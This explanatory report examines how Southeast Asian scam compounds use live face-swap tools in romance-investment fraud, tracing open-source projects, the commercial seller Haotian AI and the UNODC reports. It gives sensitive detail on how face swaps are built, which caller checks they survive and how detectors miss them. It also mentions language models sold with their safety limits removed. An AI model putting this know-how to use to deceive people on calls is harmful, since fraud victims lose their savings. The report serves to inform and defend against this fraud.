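# Southeast Asian scam compounds and their use of open-source face-swap tools

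## Scam compounds and live face-swapping up to 2024

A scam compound is a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficked, carry out online fraud in shifts. The best-known ones stand in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, mostly under the control of Chinese-speaking crime groups. Their staple is the pig-butchering scam: someone befriends or romances a stranger online over weeks, then steers the stranger into a fake investment. (The name comes from workers' own talk of fattening a pig before the slaughter. Interpol prefers "romance baiting", on the grounds that the older term stigmatises victims and puts them off coming forward.)

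Almost all of this fraud happens through written messages, but victims sometimes ask to see who is writing to them. Since 2021, free software has let a person appear on a live video call with someone else's face. From about 2023, sellers offered live face-swapping software to the compounds, and some of it appears to build on the free code.

### Who runs the compounds, and who works in them

The scam industry grew out of gambling. Chinese and Taiwanese syndicates had set up casinos and online betting operations in border towns and special economic zones. When the COVID-19 pandemic cut their revenue, they used the same buildings and recruiting networks for fraud. Sihanoukville, a gambling town in Cambodia, was an early centre. The industry then spread to Laos and to parts of Myanmar that the central government does not control, including Myawaddy, a hub on the Thai border. This history explains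 why the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC, 2025), a research organisation in Geneva, lists repurposed hotels and casinos alongside private compounds as scam sites.

A scam compound works much like a business park. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders, found that one compound can house several "online investment companies" at once. The compound supplies offices, food and lodging, and its managers arrange protection with the local authorities. Each company has divisions that run particular scams. Outside suppliers provide much of the rest of what the companies need, from scripts and databases to customer-management software and money laundering, according to GI-TOC's *Scam centres* (2026). Companies would buy face-swap software in the same way.

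The sites' ultimate owners are harder to identify because militias, local strongmen and tycoons with ties to ruling families shield them. In the biggest case so far, US prosecutors indicted Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, in October 2025 on charges of wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering. They tied him to at least ten compounds. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China.

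A large compound resembles a small town. In UN News' *Crushing the scam farms*, a speaker at one site listed restaurants, dormitories, barbershops "and even a karaoke bar", which allow workers to stay for months, often without a choice. Rescued people described torture as punishment for wanting to leave or for missing the day's quota of stolen money. Many had answered a false job advertisement, crossed a border and lost their passports on arrival. Debt is another reason they stay, because the companies charge inflated prices for amenities. One insider told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air". Some workers come knowingly, for the pay. Nobody has a good count of how many, though the UN human rights office now cites estimates of at least 300,000 people working in the region's scam operations.

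The offices are surprisingly conventional, with human resources departments, formal training and written playbooks. Gressel and colleagues used staffing data and floor plans that trafficking survivors had sketched to map one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Some 87% did the low-level work of finding and befriending victims. The other 13% were management, who took the money, laundered it and handled strategy and technical matters. These percentages are an illustration from one division rather than an industry average, but the split between low-level workers and management came up throughout the interviews.

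### One scam from the first message to the last

Gressel and colleagues call the stages Hook, Line and Sinker. The hook is a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, or a message on a dating site. The profile is fake, and often registered with an identity that the company bought for $70 to $100. Workers send these openers in bulk; in one compound in Laos, each had about ten phones. When somebody answers, the worker first fills in a kind of form about them. A Malaysian survivor of a Myawaddy compound listed the required items, which included name, age, job, city, family, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue, and drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. The worker moves promising targets to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy, which puts the conversation beyond the dating site's fraud checks.

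The worker then writes to the target every day for weeks or months, mirroring the target's interests and telling a consistent life story. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The bosses had picked that trade because most men would not ask much about it and because it made the persona seem not to need anyone's money. Much of the text comes from a script, and several workers may take turns writing as one persona. The worker brings up investment late and casually, as something the persona is good at and would be glad to teach.

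Once the target trusts the persona, the worker has to hand the conversation to a senior specialist. The target then opens an account on a fake trading platform that looks genuine. One trafficked worker in Sihanoukville had heard that a replica site, including source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The first small investments show a profit, and the victim can often withdraw real money, which is the most persuasive part of the scheme. The scammers then press for larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the platform shows a fee, a frozen account or a system error, each of which supposedly requires another payment to resolve. Losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

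The video call belongs to the middle stage of the scam. Before sending savings on the advice of someone they have never met, a victim can check who that person is by asking for a call. The worker usually can't appear on camera because he is not the woman in the photographs. Before live face swaps, he could claim his camera was broken, keep postponing the call, or find a woman who looked enough like the photographs to appear briefly. A correspondent's failure to appear on camera after a month of daily messages was therefore one of the few warning signs an ordinary person could act on. A convincing swap removes that warning and probably also leaves the victim believing they have checked. The calls can be short, and Gressel and colleagues describe them as rare, with operators using either deepfake tools or a brief stand-in.

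### How a live face swap works

Video commonly shows 25 or 30 still pictures a second, so a live face swap has to finish a new picture every 33 to 40 milliseconds. Each picture goes through much the same steps as in a swap on recorded video, which can run more slowly. *DeepFaceLab* (2020), a paper by the developers of the most widely used open-source tool for recorded video, describes those steps.

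The software first finds the face in the frame and places landmarks, which are points on features such as the corners of the eyes, the lips and the jaw. It uses these to measure how the head has moved and tilted, then rotates and scales the face into a standard upright crop. This step, called alignment, makes the next one much easier. A neural network uses the crop to draw a new face that keeps the expression and head angle but has another person's features. The software then reverses the alignment, lays the new face over the old one, softens the join with a mask and adjusts the skin colour. Finally, it sends the finished frame to the calling app through a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as an ordinary webcam.

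The drawing step has two designs. In the older one, a network learns one particular face from thousands of pictures and can draw only that face. In the newer one, a recognition network converts a single photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures what distinguishes the face, and a general-purpose network draws a face to match. The general-purpose network has learned from millions of images how faces look when they turn, talk and smile, so it can estimate how the face looks from angles the photo doesn't show.

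In either design, a real person's movements drive the swap, so asking the caller to smile or nod proves very little. The person's hair, neck, hands and room stay the same, as does the voice unless separate software alters it. A compound therefore cannot simply put any worker on camera as any persona. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) matched the volunteers in their test calls to the borrowed faces by gender and ethnic group, because mismatches in these two traits most reliably spoil the result.

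The typical faults follow from these steps. If the landmarks jitter, the face flickers, and a poor mask leaves a visible edge. Hands or other objects in front of the face can disrupt both the landmarks and the mask. At steep angles the face looks less like the intended person, because the network has seen few faces from the side and many landmarks are out of view. The Next Web's *Want to spot a deepfake video caller?* (2022) reported a demonstration by the London startup Metaphysic.ai in which most of the celebrity swaps were impressive from the front but broke down when the volunteer turned a full 90 degrees. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) noted that live swaps also remain lower in quality than edited ones because they sacrifice detail for speed.

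Current face-swap tools still leave faults that software can detect. Firc and colleagues recorded 108 sessions with six volunteers, a third of them genuine and the rest with live swaps, and scored the video with an existing deepfake detector. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector separated fake from real sessions at 0.878 when people sat still and at 0.988 across a series of requested movements. The median time to complete a requested gesture was also longer with the two swap tools, at 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, than in genuine sessions, at 3.1 seconds, though part of the difference comes from the virtual camera. The experiment did not test human viewers, and an infatuated person looking at a phone screen for two minutes is much easier to fool than a detector.

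### From DeepFaceLive to Deep-Live-Cam

Free tools for altering one's face in a video call existed before 2021. Avatarify, which the Daily Dot covered in 2020, used a person's movements to animate a single still picture on Zoom or Skype. In one staged call, a participant appeared as Elon Musk. The video showed only the animated picture, not the user's real head or room.

DeepFaceLive, a more advanced tool, came from a Russian developer known only as Iperov, who was also a main developer of DeepFaceLab. Iperov opened a repository for it on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2020, showed footage on a deepfake forum in April 2021 and released the program in mid-2021. A month after the release, Thalen reported in *Real-time deepfakes could bring chaos to your next Zoom call* that streamers were already playing with it. One Russian user appeared in random video chats as Arnold Schwarzenegger.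 A creator who praised the software told Thalen that criminals would undoubtedly use it, and users of the Russian network VK were already speculating about how.

DeepFaceLab trains a model of a face, and DeepFaceLive applies the finished model to a webcam feed. Training was the hard part. Kohler and colleagues wrote that it required 5,000 or more images of the person under widely varying conditions, which they noted would hamper anyone trying to impersonate, say, a bank manager. Training also took practice. On the *DeepFaceLab* page, the developer, iperov, told users that there was no "make everything ok" button and that they should spend time building their skills.

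Iperov has since stopped work on both DeepFaceLive and DeepFaceLab. According to iperov's *DeepFaceLive* page, the developer archived that project on 9 November 2023, which makes it read-only. But the code-tracking service Ecosyste.ms records a change on 8 November 2024, so Iperov must have reopened the project and then archived it again. DeepFaceLab closed on 13 November 2024. People can still download and run both programs. Firc and colleagues used DeepFaceLive for half of their attack sessions in 2026.

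Deep-Live-Cam, the next tool to become popular, grew out of *Roop* rather than Iperov's tools. Roop, a 2023 project, offered to replace the face in a video using one image, with "No dataset, no training". Its developer gave it up after a dispute that summer, unwilling to oversee software "with such ethical issues". Deep-Live-Cam, which runs the same kind of swap on a live webcam, appeared on GitHub in September 2023 but drew little notice until August 2024. Clips of it then spread on social media, and it briefly topped GitHub's list of trending projects, according to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*. The program mostly puts an interface around existing parts, chiefly a swapping model called inswapper and a second model, GFPGAN, that sharpens the result. Unlike Iperov's tools, it is still being developed. By mid-November 2026 Ecosyste.ms counted 98,186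 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and the latest change was little more than a week old.

Because a face swap needed only a single photo, users no longer had to collect thousands of images, spend hours or days training a model, or know how to train one well. This helps pig-butchering scammers more than pranksters. Scammers often build a persona from pictures taken from a stranger's social media account, which might yield a few dozen usable shots but hardly ever 5,000, and they no longer have to train a new model for each new persona.

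The break should not be overstated, however. DeepFaceLive already included ready-made faces of people who do not exist, so a fraudster content with one of those never had to train a model, and it later added a single-photo mode of its own. Roop needed only one photo, but its own instructions described installation as unsuitable for beginners, which left room for others to sell easier-to-install versions.

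### What "open-source" means here

DeepFaceLive and Deep-Live-Cam are open-source tools, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify their code, subject to their licences. These licences, the GPL and the closely related AGPL, also allow people to sell the software, provided that anyone who passes on a modified version offers its source code on the same terms.

The code cannot swap faces without a model file, which holds the numbers that the neural network learned in training and can carry separate licence terms. The clearest example is Inswapper, made by the Hong Kong startup InsightFace. The company's *Enterprise Face & Person AI* describes the model as the "de facto standard for open-source face swapping". InsightFace's code is free for any use, including commercial use, but its trained models are free only for non-commercial academic research, and businesses have to buy a licence.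 The company also sells access to more accurate models that it does not release. Deep-Live-Cam's code is open and anyone can download the Inswapper model it uses, but few may lawfully use that model to make money.

A seller of paid software can take the free code and the downloadable model, add a tidy interface and customer support, and charge for the package, quite possibly in breach of both licences. Another seller might train its own model or license a closed one. The results may look the same on a video call, so anyone who wants to show that a commercial product such as Haotian AI is based on the open tools needs evidence from inside the program or an admission from the people who built it.

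## The UNODC report of October 2024 and its sequels

Writers who connect the compounds to open-source face-swapping often cite the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which helps governments fight trafficking and organised crime. They usually mean *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud*, a policy brief of about 130 pages that UNODC's Bangkok office published in October 2024. Only about a page of it concerns software for live face swaps, and one of its footnotes is in tension with the surrounding text.

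### How UNODC gathered its evidence

UNODC's analysts read indictments, case files, court documents and company records, and consulted police and intelligence agencies inside and outside the region. They also collected data from thousands of Telegram marketplaces, groups and channels that they attributed to Asian crime networks and their suppliers. They searched this material for keywords in several languages, with some help from a language model that looks up documents before it answers.

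The report's section on AI, pages 114 to 124, relies mostly on advertisements, police press releases and figures from security companies. Unlike a case file, an advertisement can't show that a particular group did something, only that somebody hopes to sell something. Several footnotes cite a meeting of analysts in Bangkok in August 2024 or one that Japan's police held in Tokyo a month later, and outsiders can hardly check what people said there. UNODC thanks 23 organisations by name for data and analysis, most of them companies that sell security or investigative services. It also warns that the report has not been formally edited.

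Much of the AI section covers translation software, programs that run dozens of messaging accounts on one computer, sextortion with faked explicit images, AI-written malware, and 17 language models with their safety limits removed. The passage on live face-swapping is short. UNODC had found more than ten suppliers of deepfake software that targeted fraud groups in Southeast Asia, mainly through Telegram marketplaces. The suppliers promised one-click swaps, automatic alignment and high-resolution output. Some had added voice changing, and some offered same-day on-site installation in several countries.

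That is decent evidence of a market, since ten sellers probably wouldn't compete for scammers' money and keep technicians on call if nobody was buying. But the AI section contains no test of the software, no sales figures and no example of its use from a raided compound.

### What rose by 600%

The report's best-known figure on deepfakes is a rise of more than 600% between February and July 2024 in mentions of them on the Telegram marketplaces and forums that UNODC monitored. A seller who posts the same advertisement every day adds about thirty mentions a month, even without gaining a customer, and a buyer's complaint that the product doesn't work also counts. The total could also rise because the monitored groups got busier, and UNODC does not explain whether it followed the same groups throughout. The vertical axis of its chart stops at 2,000 mentions. If the percentage comes from that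 series, the count started below 300, which is low enough for a rise of several hundred mentions to produce a large percentage.

UNODC overreached slightly in using the number to show that criminals were both advertising and deploying AI tools, since the number supports only the claim about advertising.

Press accounts went further. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Fraud Cost up to $37bn in Southeast Asia Last Year* dropped the word "mentions" and reported a 600% increase in deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups. JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024) described the content as "connected to criminal activities". Six months later, JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* (2025) reported a 600% surge in deepfake content "tied to fraud". A reader of that last article would reasonably conclude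 that deepfake scams had increased sevenfold, but UNODC never measured the number of scams.

UNODC also repeated figures from companies, and these count other things again.

| Rise | Who counted | What they counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 600% | UNODC | Mentions of deepfakes on monitored Telegram marketplaces and forums | February to July 2024 |
| 1,530% | Sumsub | Deepfake incidents in the Asia-Pacific region | 2022 to 2023 |
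| 704% | iProov | Face-swap attacks that feed false video into a system | First to second half of 2023 |
| 900% | Point Predictive | Messages with related keywords in 25 Telegram fraud forums | February to March 2024 |

Sumsub and iProov sell identity checks to banks and other businesses. They mostly see attempts to open or enter an account with somebody else's face, which is a different crime from courting a stranger on a video call. They also gain customers when deepfakes look frightening. UNODC attributed the 1,530% to "some studies" and cited Sumsub in a note, but Silicon Republic's *Southeast Asian criminal groups run amok on Telegram, UN says* presented it as the UN report's own finding. Point Predictive's 900% measures a jump in keyword counts within a single month, so it is useful mainly as a warning about such counts.

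In 2026, Biometric Update's *Deepfakes become part of organized crime’s industrial technology stack*, an article about a newer UNODC report, included yet another 600% figure. This one comes from Shufti, another seller of identity checks, and is unrelated to the Telegram count.

### Footnote 131

UNODC wrote that AI had "lowered the barriers to entry" for criminal networks without technical skills, but acknowledged that "some limitations" remained. According to footnote 131, criminal groups in the region still preferred human models for investment, romance and impersonation fraud because of "significant inadequacies" in the real-time deepfake software that regional sellers offered. UNODC added in the footnote that chatbots were still poor at conveying feelings, which kept the groups from automating the written conversations.

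UNODC's note that scammers hired a person when they needed a face on a call deserves much more attention than its small print suggests. It is the only place in the AI section where UNODC describes what scammers chose in that situation, and the executive summary repeats it, so it was hardly a stray remark. The note is weaker because UNODC introduces it with "there is indication" and cites nothing. Still, it runs counter to the theme of the section, and UNODC had little reason to include it unless somebody had given the agency fairly definite information.

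The footnote and the main text can both be right. AI made it easier to produce a fake profile, a script or a message in a language the worker doesn't speak. A worker can look over all of these before sending them and try again if the result is poor. A live call allows no second attempt, and a face that flickers for a moment can undo a month of patient messages. So barriers could fall for most of the scam while staying fairly high for the video call. (The footnote treats hired models and deepfakes as alternatives, though a hired model can also wear a face swap.)

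It describes the products on sale up to about the autumn of 2024. Deep-Live-Cam had become popular only that August, and UNODC expected developers to overcome many of the problems "imminently". Benedikt Hofmann, then deputy head of UNODC's Bangkok office, spoke to VOA the same month about scammers' use of AI, and VOA described more convincing deepfakes for video calls as an emerging threat. That description fits the footnote better than the main text.

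### Does the report document DeepFaceLive?

DeepFaceLive, Iperov's free program, does not appear in the report's executive summary, AI section or conclusions, though people sometimes cite the report as evidence that compounds use it.

The idea probably comes from UNODC's statement that "the advertised software" uses YOLOv5, a fast program for detecting objects in pictures, to find the face, and Google's FaceMesh to map its landmarks. The singular is odd after a sentence about more than ten suppliers. UNODC does not specify which product it meant, or whether its analysts examined a copy or relied on the seller's description.

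It is reasonable to infer a connection to DeepFaceLive, which can use both components. But they are freely available, general-purpose parts, and a developer who had never opened DeepFaceLive could easily pick the same two. The model that draws the new face would be a much better clue to the software's origins, but UNODC does not identify it. The report therefore documents a market for live face-swapping software and two parts of at least one product, but not a connection to DeepFaceLive.

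UNODC claims more broadly that the growing availability of open-source tools widens the range of crimes people can commit. Its examples are defeating biometric identity checks and creating material for sextortion, rather than video calls in romance scams. It names no face-swapping tool here and cites no evidence for the claim. A diagram later in the section places open-source AI at the start of a path that leads to deepfake software sold as a service, with round-the-clock customer support. The path is plausible, but the diagram does not show that any seller followed it.

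### Arup, Lamphun and the other cases

UNODC acknowledged that detailed reports of deepfake incidents in the region were scarce. The biggest case it described involved Arup, a British engineering firm whose Hong Kong office lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). In January 2024 an employee received an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London. He then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and several senior managers were all deepfakes. UNODC calls this a real-time deepfake but doesn't explain how the criminals produced the participants or whether any of them answered a question, so it's hard to know how much live face-swapping was involved.

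The case from Lamphun, a city in northern Thailand, is closer to the calls in a pig-butchering scam. A policewoman there ran a popular social media page about leaving accounting for the police. Fraudsters used her image to impersonate her on video calls and imitated her voice. Thai police warned the public in June 2024, adding that officers do not use the messaging app Line for official business. UNODC said such software could replace the teams of actors and mock police stations that impersonation scams had used until then, but its report does not describe a group that had replaced its actors.

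UNODC traces neither case to a scam compound. It does not say who defrauded Arup, and it attributes the Lamphun calls only to "fraud syndicates". The crimes also differ from pig-butchering. Arup's employee believed he was obeying his boss, and the people the fake policewoman called thought they were dealing with the authorities. The remaining examples are mostly doctored recordings for a mass audience, such as videos in which Singapore's leaders seemed to endorse investments.

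Two less well-known passages in the report link deepfakes to the region more firmly than the Arup case does. ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese non-profit that works with the country's cyber security centre, told UNODC about sextortion groups in and around the Golden Triangle, the borderlands of Myanmar, Laos and Thailand. Some befriended victims through fake profiles, then used deepfakes in video calls that they recorded. The report also describes GoldFactory, a mainly Chinese-speaking group whose malware steals face scans and identity documents from phones so that criminals can create face swaps and get into bank accounts. ChongLuaDao found fraud groups using this malware from internet addresses in Cambodia and Laos. Neither scheme is a romance scam, and the internet addresses do not identify a particular compound.

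### Deepfakes in the reports of 2025 and 2026

UNODC's next report on the subject, *Inflection Point*, came out in April 2025. Its main new finding, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, was that Asian crime groups were spreading into more remote parts of the region and well beyond it, partly to hedge against police raids. On deepfakes, JURIST's summary cited the 600% figure from early 2024, which was by then about a year old.

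In July 2026, UNODC published *An Interconnected Criminal Ecosystem*, a threat assessment for the whole region. Biometric Update quotes a passage stating that generative AI has "dramatically reduced the technical barriers and workforce requirements" for sophisticated fraud. The passage lists using "real-time deepfake video and voice during live calls" among the things criminals can now do, alongside phishing messages and translation. UNODC had described live deepfakes as inadequate in 2024, but now presented them as ordinary equipment.

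The change is believable because the software did improve in those two years, though that doesn't show how often compounds use it. Koroleva's (2026) *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* and The Eastleigh Voice's *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven* both report UNODC's finding that malvertising, the delivery of malware through advertising networks, rose by 42% in 2025, but neither gives a figure for deepfakes.

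The claim about smaller workforces fits poorly with another of UNODC's findings. People from at least 80 countries and territories have been found in the region's compounds, and recruiters have been advertising for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish, Norwegian and other European languages. If AI could handle conversations in dozens of languages, recruiters would have less need to look for people who speak them. The operations may be growing so fast that they need both AI and human speakers, or the software may still be unable to do the delicate parts of the job.

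### Where the loss estimates come from

All these reports are better known for their estimates of money lost. For 2023, UNODC put the losses of victims in East and Southeast Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion. It started from the losses that people had reported in twelve countries and territories, including China, Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and scaled each one up to allow for people who never report:

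estimated loss = reported loss × (100 ÷ reporting rate in per cent)

If victims in one country report losses of $1 billion, the estimate is $2 billion at a reporting rate of 50% and $5 billion at 20%. The result therefore depends heavily on a rate that nobody can observe directly, and the note that gives the formula omits the rates used. The method also assumes that unreported losses resemble reported ones, but people may not bother to report small losses and may be too ashamed to report losing their savings in a romance scam.

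UNODC checked its estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion with a second method. It multiplied the estimated number of scam workers in the ten member states of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, by the average amount each one brings in, and got $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year. It acknowledged that both inputs were uncertain. The overlap between the two ranges is weaker support than it seems, because they measure different things. The first covers losses by victims in East and Southeast Asia, regardless of who defrauded them, though UNODC attributed most of the losses to groups based in Southeast Asia. The second covers what workers in Southeast Asia take from victims anywhere, including Americans and Europeans. The Record compared the first range with a US Institute of Peace estimate of $64 billion a year, which is larger partly because it counts victims worldwide.

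UNODC estimated 2025 scam losses at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026) gave this estimate alongside the 2023 range, and South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026) reported that losses had at least tripled. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) misprinted the lower figure as 8.3 billion.

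The 2025 range adds Australia and New Zealand, so the two ranges do not cover the same places. Even if they did, "at least triple" would be too strong. The top of the 2025 range is 3.1 times the top of the 2023 range, but the true figures could lie anywhere within the two ranges, and the bottom of the 2025 range is only 2.4 times the top of the 2023 range.

The extra countries can't plausibly explain the whole gap, though. The smallest possible difference between the estimates is about $51 billion, which would be more than $1,500 per resident of Australia and New Zealand. Losses probably did rise a great deal. How much of the increase is real depends on whether UNODC kept the same definition of a scam and assumed similar reporting rates, because halving an assumed rate doubles the estimate even if the number of victims stays the same. Neither total separates out losses from deepfake scams.

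## Paid face-swap software and hired face models, 2023 to 2026

Haotian AI, a Chinese-language business in Phnom Penh, is the best-documented seller of live face swaps. It opened a Telegram channel in October 2023. Blockchain analysts have traced its income, and a journalist has bought and tried the software. A person still has to sit in front of the camera, so compounds hire face models. The advertisements for these jobs are almost as informative as Haotian's.

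### A shop for scammers

Haotian makes little effort to hide that it sells to scammers. *Haotian AI*, an article on the fraud blog FrankonFraud, quotes an advertisement aimed at people whose chats lack "authenticity" and trust. The advertisement ends, "After all, how could such a beautiful girl lie, right?" Hong Kong police had advised the public to ask callers to wave a hand in front of their faces, which disrupted most face swaps at the time. Haotian then advertised that its customers could cover and pinch their faces without causing flaws in the swap. A company that made video effects for entertainers would have little reason to respond to police advice about fraud.

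Haotian also claims to have hundreds of programmers and twenty years of AI research, which nobody can verify. TEHTRIS's *Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025), a report by a security company, found a storefront in Phnom Penh, a cluster of Telegram groups for sales and support, several resellers and an apparent sister brand called FaceWap AI. One promotion offered version 5.0 for 1,280 USDT, a digital token pegged to the dollar, with on-site installation in Phnom Penh. FrankonFraud listed packages from $1,200 to $9,900. TEHTRIS also says Haotian has chatbots that can conduct whole romances without human operators. That claim is based largely on diagrams that TEHTRIS drew from Telegram material, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that compounds still recruit people to chat.

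Haotian and its buyers have little reason to trust each other. A guarantee marketplace solves this problem. It is a network of Telegram channels where an escrow service backs deals between criminals and their suppliers. According to RUSI, a British security think tank, each merchant leaves a deposit that the marketplace can use to compensate a customer who doesn't get what they paid for. TEHTRIS reports that Huione Guarantee, the marketplace Haotian used, also held the buyer's money until the buyer confirmed that the product had arrived.

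Huione Guarantee, a marketplace owned by a Cambodian conglomerate, had received more than $31 billion by the time it went offline, according to the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic. Its merchants mostly sold money laundering services, stolen data and websites, and some merchants on marketplaces of this kind sold electrified shackles. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* also describes advertisements there for tools that change a person's voice and face. A compound manager could therefore buy face swaps in the same place, and with the same protection, as other goods and services the business needed.

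Payments give a rough idea of how much Haotian has sold. For a December 2025 WIRED investigation, Elliptic traced more than 3,500 payments worth at least $3.9 million to four Haotian wallets, with almost half tied to the Huione marketplace. Chainalysis, a competing firm, later traced more than $4 million going back to October 2023. The two companies probably counted many of the same payments, so their totals can't be added together, but their agreement makes the estimate fairly reliable. The average payment in Elliptic's trace was about $1,100, close to the price of a basic package. The number of payments doesn't show how many people use the software, because customers renew and buy extra faces, and a single customer may be a company with hundreds of workers.

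Haotian's official Telegram channel disappeared when WIRED asked Telegram for comment, but Haotian, which deals with its customers in private chats, kept releasing updates and taking orders. By April 2026 it was advertising a new product that gets customers past the selfie checks banks and exchanges use to verify identity.

### What 404 Media bought

Joseph Cox of the technology news site 404 Media obtained a copy of Haotian's face-swap software in the spring of 2026. He described the purchase in *HELLO BOSS*, and ChongLuaDao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026) is a translated version. Cox wrote to Haotian through Google Translate and made no progress for weeks. In March the staff became more responsive, sent him the specifications of a good gaming PC and asked for screenshots to prove he had one.

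A Haotian technician then wanted to install the program over a remote connection. Cox did not want Haotian to have access to a newsroom computer, so Tom Cross, head of threat research at GetReal Security, provided a test machine. Cross watched the technician create a separate disk partition, switch off the firewall and other Windows protections, load the program and update the graphics driver within minutes. The licence cost $1,998 a year, and each custom face cost another $498. Haotian asked for three to eight photos, taken from the front with nothing covering the face. Cox sent nine selfies, wearing glasses in some to see whether anybody would object, and received his custom face the same day.

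In the first trial, Cross wore Cox's face in a dim hotel room, and it looked stretched over a head of the wrong shape. Haotian's support staff explained that the program replaces only the facial features, so the person on camera needs a face shaped like the target's. Ian McGrew, a product manager at GetReal, was a closer match. He used a gaming laptop on public Wi-Fi in a Starbucks, and the swap was good enough to make Cox shout when he joined the Microsoft Teams call. According to 404 Media, the swap remained convincing while McGrew tugged at his cheek, rubbed his chin and put a hand over his nose.

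The program did fail some harder tests. McGrew could pass a hand in front of his face if he kept his fingers together, but spread fingers warped the picture, and his eyes bulged when he brought his fingers near them. Asking a caller to wave is therefore little protection against this program. Asking for spread fingers is better, but an undistorted picture is still weak evidence that the face is real, since the next version may handle spread fingers.

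The test used only two stand-ins and one face, Cox's own, and he knew he was watching a face swap. But he knows his own face far better than a victim knows a persona from a set of photographs. The demonstration makes it quite believable that Haotian's software could fool someone on a short call, provided the operators choose the stand-in and lighting carefully.

Software may be no better than people at spotting Haotian's face swaps. A co-author of a June 2025 study told Cox that Xception, a deepfake-detection neural network, correctly classified about 89% of control samples but labeled almost all of the Haotian samples as genuine. A different detector did well against the two tools that Firc and colleagues tested, so the failure may reflect a weakness of Xception rather than a special strength of Haotian.

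### Is it built on open-source tools?

Cross also went through the program's files and found several popular AI libraries for selecting, swapping and refining faces. One component was inswapper, the InsightFace model that Deep-Live-Cam also uses to swap faces. ChongLuaDao's version of the article quotes him as saying that many popular open-source face-swapping tools, such as FaceFusion, include inswapper.

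This is much stronger evidence than the two general-purpose parts that UNODC mentioned, because inswapper draws the new face. The copy sold in 2026 very likely relied on a model anyone can download. It is less certain that Haotian also copied its code from an open-source program. A developer could write a new program around inswapper without copying any code from Deep-Live-Cam or FaceFusion, and nothing Cross described points to DeepFaceLive. Cross was also only one examiner with one copy, and Haotian may have sold something different in 2023. 404 Media seems right to have called Haotian "likely based on open source face swap tools" in the English introduction, which beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* reproduces.

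InsightFace told Cox that criminal use of inswapper breaks its licence terms. The company did not say it had examined Haotian's files. Haotian replied only "OK" to Cox's detailed questions.

Inswapper needs only one photo of each new face and no additional training, yet Haotian asks for several photos and charges $498 for a custom "model". Haotian may combine the photos into one steadier embedding, which would cost almost nothing, or it may train an additional model of the face.

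If the core software is free, buyers are mostly paying for service. Haotian set up a private support group for Cox, sent instructions for feeding the swapped video into WhatsApp and Zoom, and handled the installation. Ngo Minh Hieu, ChongLuaDao's founder, gave Cox a video that appears to show Haotian staff installing the software in a Phnom Penh office building. This help may matter more than a slightly better picture to a manager whose staff are good at charming people but can't configure a graphics driver.

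Cox also came across other face-swap tools, including Xiaomi Technology AI, Ark Technology AI and Panda AI, which supposedly works with WhatsApp on phones. ChongLuaDao told him that compounds also use free open-source programs and software they develop themselves or commission from contractors. This is the most direct statement so far that compounds use the free tools, and it comes from people who investigate the compounds, but Cox's article gives no documented example.

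### The people on camera

Haotian's advice about face shape helps explain why the same bosses both buy software and hire models. A compound gains a lot from employing a suitable person.

Recruiters advertise two versions of the job. An "AI model" makes calls behind a face swap, so she can appear as any persona whose face fits hers. A "real face" model appears as herself, so the company has to build the persona around her own photos and videos. The labels are loose, and FrankonFraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* uses "AI model" for anyone who takes the calls and lends their image to the scam. FrankonFraud recognised "Remina" on a Telegram recruitment channel where hundreds of men and women post videos of themselves. Two months earlier, someone had used her in an attempt to defraud his mother, which he traced to a compound in Cambodia. She had finished a one-year contract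 and wanted $5,000 to $6,000 a month. Since he could recognise her from her advertisement, she was probably showing her real face in the scam as well. That would fit UNODC's footnote about groups preferring human models.

A recruiter's offer from late October 2026 was only slightly lower, at $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a modelling job in Pakistan with a shift from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. (Le, 2026, *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*). Those hours are noon to midnight in New York, which would suit contacting American victims. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" of any nationality in Vietnam for "European love stories" and a South Asian model for Malaysia. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has studied thousands of scam job advertisements, told Le that such posts usually seek attractive women for the video calls in romance scams.

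In March 2026, WIRED reviewed recruitment advertisements for face models and found jobs with around a hundred live calls a day, or about one every seven minutes over a twelve-hour shift. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) repeats the figure. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that calls are rare, which is consistent with these advertisements because a victim may get one or two calls in the course of a scam, while a model takes calls for a whole floor of chat workers.

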